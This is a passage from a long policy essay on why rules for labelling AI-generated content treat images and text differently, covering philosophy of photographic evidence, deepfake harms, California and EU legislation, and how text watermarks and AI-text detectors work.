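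Authorship rules matter mostly for text. Of the 49 policies Manusights counted, 45 rule out AI as an author and none accepts it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* gives the usual reason, which is that a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Most journals will accept AI help with the writing once a named person takes that responsibility.

The first reasons Springer Nature gives for refusing AI images are copyright and publication ethics. In the same guidance, it warns that AI models have plagiarised text, but it asks authors to check the output and cite it properly rather than banning it. Copyright risk alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why an AI-drawn cartoon is banned when an AI-written paragraph only needs checking. A publisher could answer that authors can search for a copied sentence more easily than for a copied drawing style, but Springer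 Nature doesn't make that argument in its guidance.

Elsevier applies copyright concerns more consistently. It bars general-purpose image generators from graphical abstracts, the small visual summaries that accompany papers, and recommends dedicated scientific drawing tools because their licensing terms are clear. The concern is whether the author has the right to publish the picture, so the rule applies even if nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

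### Where the pattern holds

Most of these organisations judge images by what viewers may think they show, and text by who takes responsibility for it. YouTube and TikTok fit this pattern well. Elsevier also fits it, since it bans fake X-rays but allows AI-generated timelines, and accepts AI-assisted prose from authors who take full responsibility for it.

Fear of deception is a weaker explanation for rules about images that nobody would mistake for fact. Springer Nature refuses AI-drawn cartoons, for example, and *Science* is stricter about decorative images than about charts of real data, on which it allows some AI work. Copyright and a concern for original work explain these rules better.

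Other exceptions work the opposite way and leave realistic images unlabelled. Meta doesn't require people to label still images, and YouTube exempts thumbnails along with scripts, although a thumbnail is often the first thing a viewer sees. YouTube classes thumbnails as production assistance, and neither company argues that still images can't mislead. YouTube does require creators to disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video. Music doesn't depict an event, so listeners learn from the notice who or what made it. That is much closer to the Authors Guild's concern about books than to the reason YouTube gives for its rule.

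The pattern is also imperfect for text, because disclosure rules vary. YouTube lets creators read out AI-written scripts without disclosing it. Journals accept AI-drafted text if the authors take responsibility for every word, but the authors must still declare that they used AI. Amazon goes further and asks authors to declare AI-written text even if they have revised it thoroughly, though this is less of a burden because readers never see the declaration.

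*JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, is the hardest to reconcile with this pattern because it has long had demanding rules for text. Its representative, Hswen, said at an editors' panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) that authors must disclose the prompt as well as the model. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises the journal's August 2026 guidance, which bans AI-generated clinical images unless they are part of a disclosed research method. The guidance also tells authors not to use AI to generate opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, because these formats require "human-originated insight". This rule would exclude a chatbot-drafted letter about a drug trial even if the doctor who signed it had checked every claim against the published results and was fully answerable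 for it.

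## The case that images are evidence and text is someone's word

Judging images by what they seem to show, and text by who is responsible for it, can be defended on principle. The defence draws on philosophers' work on photographs since the 1980s and newer work on deepfakes, and it has four premises.

1. What a photograph or recording shows depends on what was in front of the camera or microphone, whatever its maker believed.
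2. For this reason, people use recordings to check what others tell them.
3. A realistic AI-generated image or recording looks as if it depended on a real event in this way, but it doesn't.
4. Text never had this link to events. Readers believe it because they trust a person or organisation that stands to lose something by being wrong.

If all four are true, realistic synthetic images need a label and text needs a responsible person.

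### Two pictures of the same dog

In a 1984 paper on "transparent pictures", the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that anyone who looks at a photograph literally sees the thing in it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, explains the idea with an 1861 painting and an 1865 photograph of Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria. On Walton's view, someone who looks at the photograph sees Looty across time, much as a telescope lets people see across space. The painting shows only what the painter saw and how he chose to paint it.

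Many philosophers doubt that anyone can now see a long-dead dog through a photograph, and Walton wasn't writing about evidence. The case for labels needs only the weaker claim that a photograph can show what the photographer didn't notice. If Looty had a torn ear that day, the photograph would have shown it regardless, whereas the painter could have left it out. Habgood-Coote (2023) makes the same point with a photobomber in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, although he rejects the conclusion that others draw from it.

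Philosophers call a claim "testimony" if people believe it because someone asserts it. The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor classes paintings with testimony and photographs with perception. Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match her memory. She looked up a photograph and concluded that her memory was right. The painter had moved the temple to improve the composition.

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin instead explained the value of photographs by the information they carry. Fallis applied a similar idea to video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). His definition, quoted in *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), is that a video carries the information that something happened if the video is more likely to exist when it happened than when it didn't. The bigger the difference, the more information the video carries.

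Suppose a video seems to show a minister taking a bribe. To use invented numbers, say such a video would have a 10% chance of surfacing if she took the bribe and a 0.1% chance if she didn't, because faking it would be hard. The video is then 100 times as likely if she is guilty, so a viewer who had put the chance of guilt at 1% should raise it to about 50%. If deepfakes become easy to make and the 0.1% rises to 5%, the video is only twice as likely if she is guilty, and the same viewer should raise the chance only to about 2%, even if the footage is genuine.

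Labels could restore some of the lost information. If four in five fakes carried a label, the chance of an unlabelled fake would fall from 5% to 1%, and a viewer who saw an unlabelled video would be about 9% confident in what it showed. This would help, but someone who wants to frame a minister has every reason not to label the video. Fallis told Axios that, with no labels at all, cheap deepfakes would make videos and photographs no better evidence "than a drawing" (Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019).

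### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they help keep testimony honest. Sometimes they correct a false statement directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until the public heard a tape of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but he resigned soon after she released an audio recording.

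Rini thinks the indirect effect matters more. People speak more carefully about public events because somebody may have filmed them. She suspects that false testimony has declined a good deal since recording became widespread, though she supports this with examples rather than measurements and accepts that it applies much less to private life.

Rini's greatest fear about deepfakes is that people will stop believing genuine recordings. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles. A campaign could now call both fake. If that becomes a normal defence, Rini argues, a recording becomes one more piece of testimony and can't settle a dispute between witnesses. People who doubt an article would then have only other people's word to check it against, even if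 a recording existed.

Diamantis and colleagues think going back to relying on testimony would be less of a disaster. Testimony is much older than recording, and courts have always had to deal with liars. Medieval courts sometimes tried the accused by ordeal, making them carry a hot iron and treating the result as God's verdict. Juries took over after the church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, but for centuries the law barred many people, including the parties to a civil dispute, from testifying because they seemed likely to lie. Modern courts admit most evidence and let each side challenge it in front of the jury. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to judge videos the same way, by their context and the people who vouch for them. Testimony would then support recordings, the reverse of Rini's account.

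This is a reasonable forecast for a courtroom, where lawyers can question whoever supplied the video. Someone scrolling through a feed can't, so a label is more useful there. But if the public learns to treat every recording as somebody's word, the second premise will no longer be true, and much of the reason for treating images differently from text will disappear.

Rini suspects this may already have happened to still photographs. When a picture from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger, a journalist who knew such pictures could be doctored looked for the video. If people now use video to check photographs, the argument supports labelling video and audio more strongly than labelling still images. Meta's labelling rule happens to make the same distinction.

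### The same idea in California

The evidence argument also appears in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), its April analysis of SB 1000. The committee begins by saying that audio recordings, video recordings and still images can be "powerful evidence of the truth". It leaves text off that list but includes it two sentences later among synthetic content that people can hardly tell from the real thing. The committee doesn't explain the difference, but the philosophers' argument would. Readers may well mistake an AI-written article for a human one, but neither is a recording of anything.

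History doesn't support the committee's further claim that fakes used to be "relatively easy to detect". In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert published scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he had made by pasting the heads of real people onto pictures of actors. Habgood-Coote reports that a historian in the 1930s still took them for ordinary photographs, though of staged events. When Arthur Conan Doyle asked Kodak technicians about two girls' photographs of fairies, they found no sign of faking, although the fairies were made of cardboard.

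### Trust in the people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote argues that people went on trusting photographs despite the many fakes because they were never relying on the camera alone. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. In the same way, someone who trusts a photograph depends on other people to take, process and publish it by decent standards. Habgood-Coote cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks trust in photography survived digital editing because professionals punish manipulation.

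Those standards took time to develop. In the 1880s American journalists commonly invented details to add colour to a story, and newspapers routinely retouched their pictures. By the late 1890s reporters had come to see faking as a disgrace, and news photographers later took a similar view.

This is a problem for the argument, because photographs and articles then depend on professional standards in much the same way. Its defenders can reply that the standards differ, since a news photographer must not interfere with the link between the scene and the picture, while a reporter must get the facts right. An AI-generated picture passed off as a photograph therefore breaks the photographer's rule even if it is accurate, whereas an accurate AI-written article that a reporter has checked doesn't break the reporter's rule. The reply works, but the first premise must now be qualified to say that a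 recording depends on the event only if people have handled it properly.

Habgood-Coote's view also gives a separate reason for labelling. He assumes that presenting an inaccurate deepfake as a real video violates the standards for sharing videos, and an honest maker can follow those standards by labelling the deepfake.

One part of his case is out of date. In 2023 he could describe most deepfakes as unconvincing and hard to make well, but the Senate committee's analysis quotes an article about OpenAI's Sora 2, an app that made photorealistic video from a written prompt and was downloaded a million times in five days. Professional standards do less good when anybody can make a convincing fake. Diamantis and colleagues add that people can't punish fakes they can't detect.

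Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both Fallis and Rini, and doubts that deepfakes are especially good at making political misinformation believable. Experiments could test this. The argument for labels requires only that viewers mistake AI-generated images for a kind of evidence they are not, even if the images are no more persuasive than text.

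### What an editor can vouch for

Readers trust text for a different reason. Rini says that when people tell others something, they imply that they mean it and know what they are talking about. Someone who keeps getting things wrong acquires a reputation "as a liar or an idiot", and the fear of that gives even dishonest people a reason to be careful. A journalist who publishes a chatbot's draft under her own name has this reason to be careful, although the chatbot does not. On this view, the EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed makes sense, because readers still have a person to rely on and to blame.

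To vouch for an AI-generated picture, an editor would have to check everything in it. Suppose a newspaper runs a generated picture of a warehouse fire, and the editor has confirmed that the warehouse burned down and that three fire engines came. The picture also shows a ladder against the east wall, a broken window on the second floor and a man in a yellow coat. These details are made up, whereas in a photograph they would be reliable even though nobody chose them, and an insurer or a neighbour might learn something from them. A short article on the fire might contain thirty claims, which the editor can check one by one.

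This point supports the argument better than any claim that photographs let us literally see the past. It explains why a careful editor's review can replace a label on an article but not on a realistic picture. It is less convincing for a 300-page report, which may contain more claims than anyone will check.

Accountability also requires that readers can find out who is responsible and that this person has something to lose. It means little if one person signs five hundred AI-written articles a day, or if the publisher is a shell company that can close and reopen under another name.

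### Victims with names

Lawmakers started with images for the simpler reason that fake pictures and voices hurt particular people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the original bill, describes fake nude images of sixteen eighth-grade pupils that circulated at a California school. It also describes a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake. In New Hampshire, between 5,000 and 20,000 people received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

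The committee's 2026 analysis, also called *California AI Transparency Act*, repeats the first two cases and adds that "nudification" websites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Both documents say that fake audio influenced Slovakia's 2023 election. Their evidence is that the recordings went viral and the candidate then lost, which doesn't show that the recordings caused the loss.

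In all these cases somebody can complain that a faker used their face or voice, or took their money. A victim is harder to find when an AI-written article slightly misleads ten thousand readers. This difference helps to explain why lawmakers dealt with images first, but it is a weak argument for labels, because a label does little to help a pupil shown in a fake nude picture. Rini quotes a Reddit user who in 2018 asked for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya: "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Bans and fast removal suit such cases much better than labels.

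Fraudsters won't label their work either, though a machine-readable marking from the AI company might catch some of them.

AI-written text can cause harm too. The 2026 analysis cites an FBI warning about AI-made profiles on social media and dating sites. Such a profile needs a photograph, but the fraud may also take weeks of affectionate messages, which a language model can write.

### Reviews, quotations and witnesses

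Suppose a kettle that nobody has bought has two hundred five-star reviews, all AI-generated. Shoppers treat the number of reviews as data. They don't know the reviewers and aren't relying on anyone's reputation. Fallis's measure applies here as it does to video. The reviews carry information only if a good kettle is more likely to get them than a bad one, and AI makes them easy to generate for both.

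A defender of the argument would answer that the fraud is that no customers wrote the reviews. It would be the same fraud if the seller had paid students to write them, while a real buyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint deceives nobody. The shop should therefore check that reviewers bought the kettle. This is a better remedy than a label, but the case still counts against the fourth premise, because these readers were not trusting any identifiable speaker.

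Invented quotations are easier for the argument to account for. A chatbot drafting a news story might attribute to the mayor a sentence she never said. Readers expect quotation marks to contain someone's exact words, so a quotation is closer to a recording than ordinary prose is. But they still rely on the journalist's word that she said it, and the mayor can demand a correction or ask to hear the tape. Labelling the story "AI-generated" wouldn't show readers which sentence was false, whereas an editor who rang the mayor's office would probably remove it. The argument would require a label on a faked screenshot of the mayor's text messages, even though it contains only text, because it looks like a record of what she wrote.

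The false eyewitness is the most difficult case. An account run by a language model might post, "I was on the bridge when it fell." Diamantis and colleagues describe deepfakes as fake at two levels, because the events never happened and the file isn't the recording it appears to be. The post can also be fake at both levels, because the bridge may never have fallen and, even if it fell exactly as described, no witness wrote the post.

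The example also shows that the fourth premise is too strong. An honest witness's account does depend on the event, through what she saw and remembered. Defenders can point out that it also depends on her honesty and memory, so readers have always had to ask whether she might be lying or mistaken. That's true, but the bridge post has no witness behind it. The consistent response is to treat invented witnesses like faked recordings and at least label them.

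Diamantis and colleagues report that English courts long preferred sealed documents to live witnesses, especially in contract disputes. The courts trusted these documents because of how people made them. People trust receipts, server logs and transcripts today for a similar reason. The distinction between evidence and testimony therefore doesn't exactly match the one between images and text. The fourth premise fits reports and opinions well, but it fits records badly.

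Defenders of this argument can hardly object to labelling AI-written text that has no accountable author, because their own logic requires it. A website may publish AI-written stories about the local council with no editor, address or traceable owner, leaving its readers with neither a recording nor a person to rely on. The label would apply only to AI-generated text, so anonymous human writers wouldn't have to identify themselves.

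The argument supports labels only on images that look like recordings. It gives a reason to label a photorealistic AI-generated loaf on a recipe page, because readers will assume that somebody followed the recipe and got that loaf. It gives no reason to label a watercolour dragon on a library poster, because nobody takes it for a record of a dragon. China's requirement to label AI-generated images in general therefore needs some other justification.

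### The rule that follows

A rule built on this argument would require a visible label on anything synthetic that appears to record a real event. That includes realistic pictures and recordings, but also faked screenshots, transcripts and witness statements. Other AI-generated text that informs the public would need either a label or a named person who had checked it and would take responsibility for it.

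The EU's rules come closest to following this argument, though they would let an editor's approval replace the label on an AI-written witness statement. California and India have adopted only the part about images. The argument doesn't support leaving AI-generated articles with neither a label nor a person responsible for them.

A label that an uploader adds is only the uploader's word, and a false one can discredit a genuine recording. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, told the Senate committee of reports that offenders were labelling real images of child abuse "AI-generated" in the hope that investigators would turn to other files. In explaining why the bill dropped the duty to offer visible labels, the committee recorded a similar concern that they would be easy to fake. To protect the value of recordings as evidence, labels need support from something the uploader can't simply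 type in, such as a watermark or signed provenance metadata.

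## The case that text cannot be marked reliably

Watermarks and signed metadata are easier to add to a picture than to a paragraph, because text offers little room for a hidden signal and loses its metadata when someone copies it. California's lawmakers relied on this difference when they removed AI-written text from the state's AI Transparency Act in 2024. But text watermarks do exist, and EU law now requires markings in text as well as images. The difficulty also applies only to markings that software adds and reads, so a publisher can still write "drafted with AI" above an article.

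### How text left California's bill

Senator Josh Becker introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) in January 2024. At that point, the bill was a single sentence stating an intent to give consumers an easy way to find out whether "images, audio, video, or text" came from generative AI.

By March the bill had gained detailed duties for AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Companies would have to put a visible notice on AI-generated text, images and video, and offer a detection tool that also worked on text. They would have to add a hidden marking to images, audio and video, but not to text. The May version kept these duties, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1. Senator Josh Becker's office announced the vote in *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, mentioning labels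 only on "images, videos, and audio", although the bill still covered text.

Industry associations opposed the May version. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) told legislators that "there isn't a program that can watermark text", said this made the bill "impossible to comply with", and asked them to remove the references to text watermarking. TechNet overstated what the bill required, since the clause on hidden markings didn't list text. It had a better case against the detection tool, because a company would have needed either a watermark or a record of everything its chatbot wrote to recognise the chatbot's writing.

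The claim that no such program existed was wrong. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) had presented a method with working code more than a year earlier. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) lists other schemes from 2022 and 2023. Google had announced in May 2024 that it would watermark text from its Gemini chatbot. TechNet could fairly have said that nobody had shown text watermarks to work across the whole industry.

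The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more careful in June. It wrote that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale", and that standards for watermarking images and video were advancing while the way to watermark text was "far less clear". It cited no tests of text watermarks. Its proposed amendments replaced the list that included text with "image, video, audio, or other digital content". The committee noted that the last three words might still include text, and suggested that the bill's authors clarify this.

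Legislators adopted that wording on 20 June and kept it in July. On 19 August they replaced "other digital content" with a reference to combinations of image, video and audio, which settled the matter. The governor signed the final Act in September.

| Version (2024) | Visible notice on text | Hidden marking in text | Detection tool for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Statement of intent only | Statement of intent only | Statement of intent only |
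| March and May | Required | Not required | Required |
| June and July | Unclear, and only if the user wants one | Unclear | Unclear |
| August and final | No | No | No |

The committee's reason applies to embedded disclosures, but the requirement for a visible notice on text was dropped too. The committee didn't explain why, and TechNet had argued almost the opposite, saying it would prefer an approach that "prioritizes disclosure in the short-term" while watermarking matured.

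The most likely explanation is that the bill regulated AI companies rather than publishers. An image generator can print a notice inside the picture, where it stays unless someone crops it out. A chatbot can put a notice above its answer, but a user who copies only the paragraphs below leaves the notice behind. The March and May versions of the bill called for visible notices to be hard to remove where technically feasible, which is rarely the case for text.

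Unreliability alone can't explain the decision, because legislators kept the duty for images even though TechNet and the committee both said that image watermarks were unreliable too. The committee warned that ordinary software could strip them and that people could add false ones to genuine pictures.

### Why text has less room for a signal

A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Software can mark the picture by raising or lowering many of these values by a step or two without anyone noticing. It can also repeat the mark across the picture, so that part of it survives if someone trims the edges.

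A paragraph of 150 English words contains only about 200 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model handles, and changing any of them changes what people read. Often several words would fit equally well, but sometimes only one will. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After the first few words, a person and a language model would both finish the sentence the same way, so nobody can tell from the words which of them wrote it, and a watermark would have to spoil the sentence by changing them.

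Metadata is also an unreliable way to mark text, because people often copy the words out of the file that holds it. The EU's code of practice therefore separates "containerised" text, which sits in a structured file, from "free-form" text, which is a string of characters. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), containerised text includes text in HTML files, the format of web pages, while free-form text includes text shown on a website, so it isn't obvious which rule applies to a news page.

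### A watermark made of word choices

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues hides the signal in the choice between words that would do equally well. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score for how well it would continue the text. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token. To add the watermark, the software does the following at each step:

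1. It computes a number from the previous token, using a fixed rule that the company can keep secret.
2. It feeds that number to a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, say a quarter.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token as usual, and starts again with new lists.

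The bonus matters when several tokens have similar scores, so the resulting text looks like ordinary prose. After "The weather was", "lovely" and "beautiful" might score about equally, and the bonus favours whichever is green. After "Barack", "Obama" scores so far above the alternatives that the model will usually choose it even if it is on the red list.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens. A person who writes without knowing the rule will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far the actual count exceeds this:

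z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens in the text, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much the count typically varies by chance.

Suppose g is 0.25 and 45% of the tokens in a passage are green. A 200-token passage then has 90 green tokens, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5, well above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use to treat a text as watermarked. They expect about three in 100,000 human-written texts to exceed that threshold.

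A 20-token sentence with the same green share has 9 green tokens, compared with 5 expected by chance, and its z is only about 2.1. About one human-written sentence in 25 would have at least that many green tokens by luck, so a detector that flagged such sentences would falsely accuse far too many people. A text needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold at a green share of 45%, and 300 at 35%, because halving the excess over chance quadruples the length required.

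The method worked well in the original tests. In one example, 28 of 36 tokens were green, where chance would have given 9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary on the green list, and detected 98.4% of them. In most of the passages they missed, the model had recited text from its training data and had almost no choice of words. They used models from 2022, which are far weaker than today's, so their figures show that the method can work but not how well it works on current chatbots.

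Predictable text is harder to mark, which matters for public information. A flu advisory that repeats official dosages and standard instructions gives a model less choice of words than a short story does, so a detector would probably need more text to find the mark. A fantasy novel should be easy to mark, though EU law doesn't require it to carry a visible label.

A company can make the watermark easier to detect by increasing the bonus, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes how this also moves the text further from what the model would otherwise have written.

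Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

Light editing usually leaves enough green tokens for detection. Thorough rewriting may remove too many of them, whether the writer wants to hide the text's origin or only to improve it. A text without a watermark may also have come from a model whose provider never added one. A positive result is therefore much better evidence that a model wrote the text than a negative result is that a person did.

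SynthID-Text, which Google described in *Nature* in October 2024, draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. A secret key gives the candidates random-looking scores, the higher score wins each round, and the overall winner goes into the text. The detector uses the key to recalculate the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated answers with and without the watermark about equally.

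SynthID-Text also works less well when wording is predictable, because if every candidate token is "Obama", the tournament doesn't affect the choice. But within weeks of the Act's signing, a large company had put a text watermark into a popular chatbot and published the method, so the claim that text watermarking was "not yet feasible at scale" was soon out of date.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

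An AI company could instead keep a record of what its system produces. The Assembly committee thought online services could do this quickly and easily, perhaps by storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each text, instead of the text itself. This would work for text that people copy unchanged. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so the company would need looser matching or the full text, and then it would hold a great deal of its users' private writing.

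Other detectors look for patterns that are common in AI writing. They need no cooperation from the AI company, which makes them attractive to teachers and editors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that offered to support SB 942 if legislators amended it, told the committee that these patterns, such as predictable wording, repetition and little variety in sentence length, also occur in bad human writing. It said one large detector had rated sections of the US Constitution as very likely to be AI-generated. This example does not show how often such detectors are wrong.

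OpenAI reported that the detector it launched in January 2023 recognised 26% of AI-written texts in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. If a university had used it on 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by chatbots, those rates would have led it to catch 260 of the chatbot essays and accuse 810 students who had done their own work, so about three in four accusations would have been false.

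Detectors have since improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found error rates close to zero for the best commercial detector they tested, although an open-source one did badly. The 2023 figures are therefore out of date as proof that detection is hopeless. Even so, a detector with a false-alarm rate of half a percent would wrongly flag 45 of the 9,000 honest students in the example.

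False accusations are easier to predict with a watermark than with a pattern detector, because the company chooses the green share and can calculate roughly how often human writing will cross the threshold. At a rate of three in 100,000, it would expect fewer than one false accusation among those 9,000 students. Testers have to measure a pattern detector's error rate on samples of writing, and the rate may be higher for people who write differently from those sampled or for models released later.

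As of June 2026, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which experts drafted, describes detection without markings, in any medium, as not "mature enough" to meet the AI Act's requirements. AI companies may offer such detection as an extra and may show the results only to verified experts.

### The EU's technical rules for text

The Code is voluntary, but it shows what the European Commission accepts as compliance with the marking duty. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Anyone who complies in some other way has to convince the authorities that their methods are adequate.

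The Code requires most content to carry both signed metadata, with a time stamp where possible, and a hidden watermark, because its drafters concluded that no single technique is good enough. Free-form text needs only the watermark, since it can't carry metadata, and very short text needs no marking.

| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | The public, if the public may see the content |
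| Text in a file such as a PDF | Yes | Yes | The public, if the public may see the content |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | No | Yes | Possibly only verified experts |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No | Nobody, as there is no marking to detect |

The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that the 200-token threshold first appeared in the final version. That threshold is cautious compared with the early experiments, in which 36 tokens could be enough to detect a mark. But predictable text needed more tokens in those experiments, and a false accusation can do real damage.

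The threshold of about 150 words still exempts most comments, product reviews and social media posts. The two hundred fake reviews of a kettle and the invented witness on the bridge would all be exempt. A technical check would be most useful for texts like these, which have no accountable author.

Watermarks in short posts can be useful even when no single post is long enough to prove anything. An account that publishes twenty posts of 20 tokens each has published 400 tokens. If 45% of those tokens are green and chance would give 25%, z for the whole account is about 9.2, far above the threshold. Investigators could use this to find networks of fake reviewers, at least if the posts came from one watermarked model, but not if companies leave short texts unmarked.

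Text markings are less useful to the public because readers may be unable to check a suspicious article, though they can check a suspicious photograph. Companies may restrict access to the detector for free-form text if its results are unreliable enough to mislead people. They must still admit verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The restriction is temporary and should end when better methods become standard. It is sensible, because an angry reader could use an unreliable score to do a writer a lot of harm.

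The Code also lets companies log their systems' output, a method it says may suit text, but it doesn't accept logging as a substitute for marking. A company that keeps logs must limit how long it keeps them and give users control over what the company stores.

Image markings have problems too. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says no technical solution yet meets all four of the AI Act's criteria: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Fact-checkers still have to upload a suspicious image to each AI company's detector in turn. The Code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

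In the health agency's flu post, the picture is more likely than the text to carry a watermark. If the chatbot exports the advisory as a Word document, the file should contain both signed metadata and a watermark. When the press officer pastes the words into a post, the metadata is lost. The watermark may survive if the advisory is long enough and the officer hasn't rewritten much of it, but an advisory under 200 tokens need not have had a watermark in the first place. The picture of the clinic starts with both metadata and a watermark, and the watermark should remain even if the social network strips the metadata.

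### What the difficulty justifies

These technical limits are a good reason to treat text differently in some rules. A platform can scan uploaded pictures for markings and add labels automatically. It can't do the same for typed or pasted posts, many of which will be too short to carry a watermark. The limits are also a good reason not to punish anyone based on a detector's score alone.

The difficulty of marking text reliably is a poor reason to exempt publishers from visible labels. A publisher knows how it produced an article without using a detector. The declarations that journals ask for and California's disclaimers on clinical messages don't depend on a watermark either. The AI Transparency Act's omission of text is more understandable, because AI companies can't control what happens to words after a user copies them. But that supports placing the duty on publishers, as the EU has done.

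Opponents of a duty to label AI text can argue that if nobody can verify compliance, only honest people will comply. A careful newspaper will add the label and accept any loss of trust, while a website that churns out AI-written articles will leave it off. Readers who have learned to expect labels on AI text may then take the website's articles for human work, giving it an unfair advantage over the newspaper. This objection is serious, and it becomes stronger the more a label disadvantages those who use it.

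However, this argument holds only if the evidence has to come from the text. Shoppers can't taste whether an egg is free-range, so inspectors visit the farm. Similarly, a regulator could ask a publisher for drafts, invoices and the records of its chatbot accounts, and employees could report a false claim. This could work for a company with staff and an address but will rarely work for an anonymous website run from abroad.

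The EU has made such inspections harder than they need to be. Publishers that rely on human review to avoid the label must document how they organise it, but Freshfields points out that they don't have to record each review. An inspector may therefore find no record of whether anyone checked a particular article.

Labels on images are also hard to enforce. Someone who makes a deep fake with a generator that adds no markings, and posts it without a label, leaves investigators little evidence. Lawmakers in the EU and India have still required labels on realistic images, because they expect many companies and users to comply. The same reasoning would support requiring professional publishers to label AI-written text. It gives much less support to requiring labels on every private post, because there are no business records to inspect and the text is often too short to mark.

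## Two cases against treating text and images differently

Some critics of treating text and images differently want AI-generated text labelled as widely as AI-generated images. Others would stop labelling content in either medium merely because AI made it, and would act against deception or harm instead. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech is an obstacle to both proposals.

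### The case for labelling text

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) accused companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism" and wanted them held liable. By a counterfeit person he meant an AI system that can pass for human online. He called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" in an extract reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He wanted the law to forbid both creating them and passing them along, much as it does with counterfeit money.

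Dennett's reason was political. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he feared that whoever controlled people's attention with such systems would end up controlling the people. The computer scientist Philip Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, thought the proposal sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay "alarmist". Dennett's claim that counterfeit people are the most dangerous artifacts in history is hard to defend given that nuclear weapons exist, but the case for labelling text doesn't depend on it.

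Suppose a property developer wants a town council to believe that residents support a new car park. Writing 10,000 different letters by hand, at twenty minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. A language model could write them in an afternoon, mention each supposed sender's street, and make some sound like pensioners and others like students. A councillor reading one of these letters would see no flaw like the odd shadow or sixth finger that can give away an AI-generated image, and would have no reason to look for one. Every statement about parking might be true, but the letters would still falsely imply that 10,000 residents had written to the council.

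That falsehood matters because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a local well is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and knows that strangers who post about wells are right 80% of the time. One post saying the well is unsafe makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is. Three independent posts make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, so the reader should be about 98% sure. But if one person had a model write all three, they provide no more evidence than a single post, and the reader should be only 80% sure.

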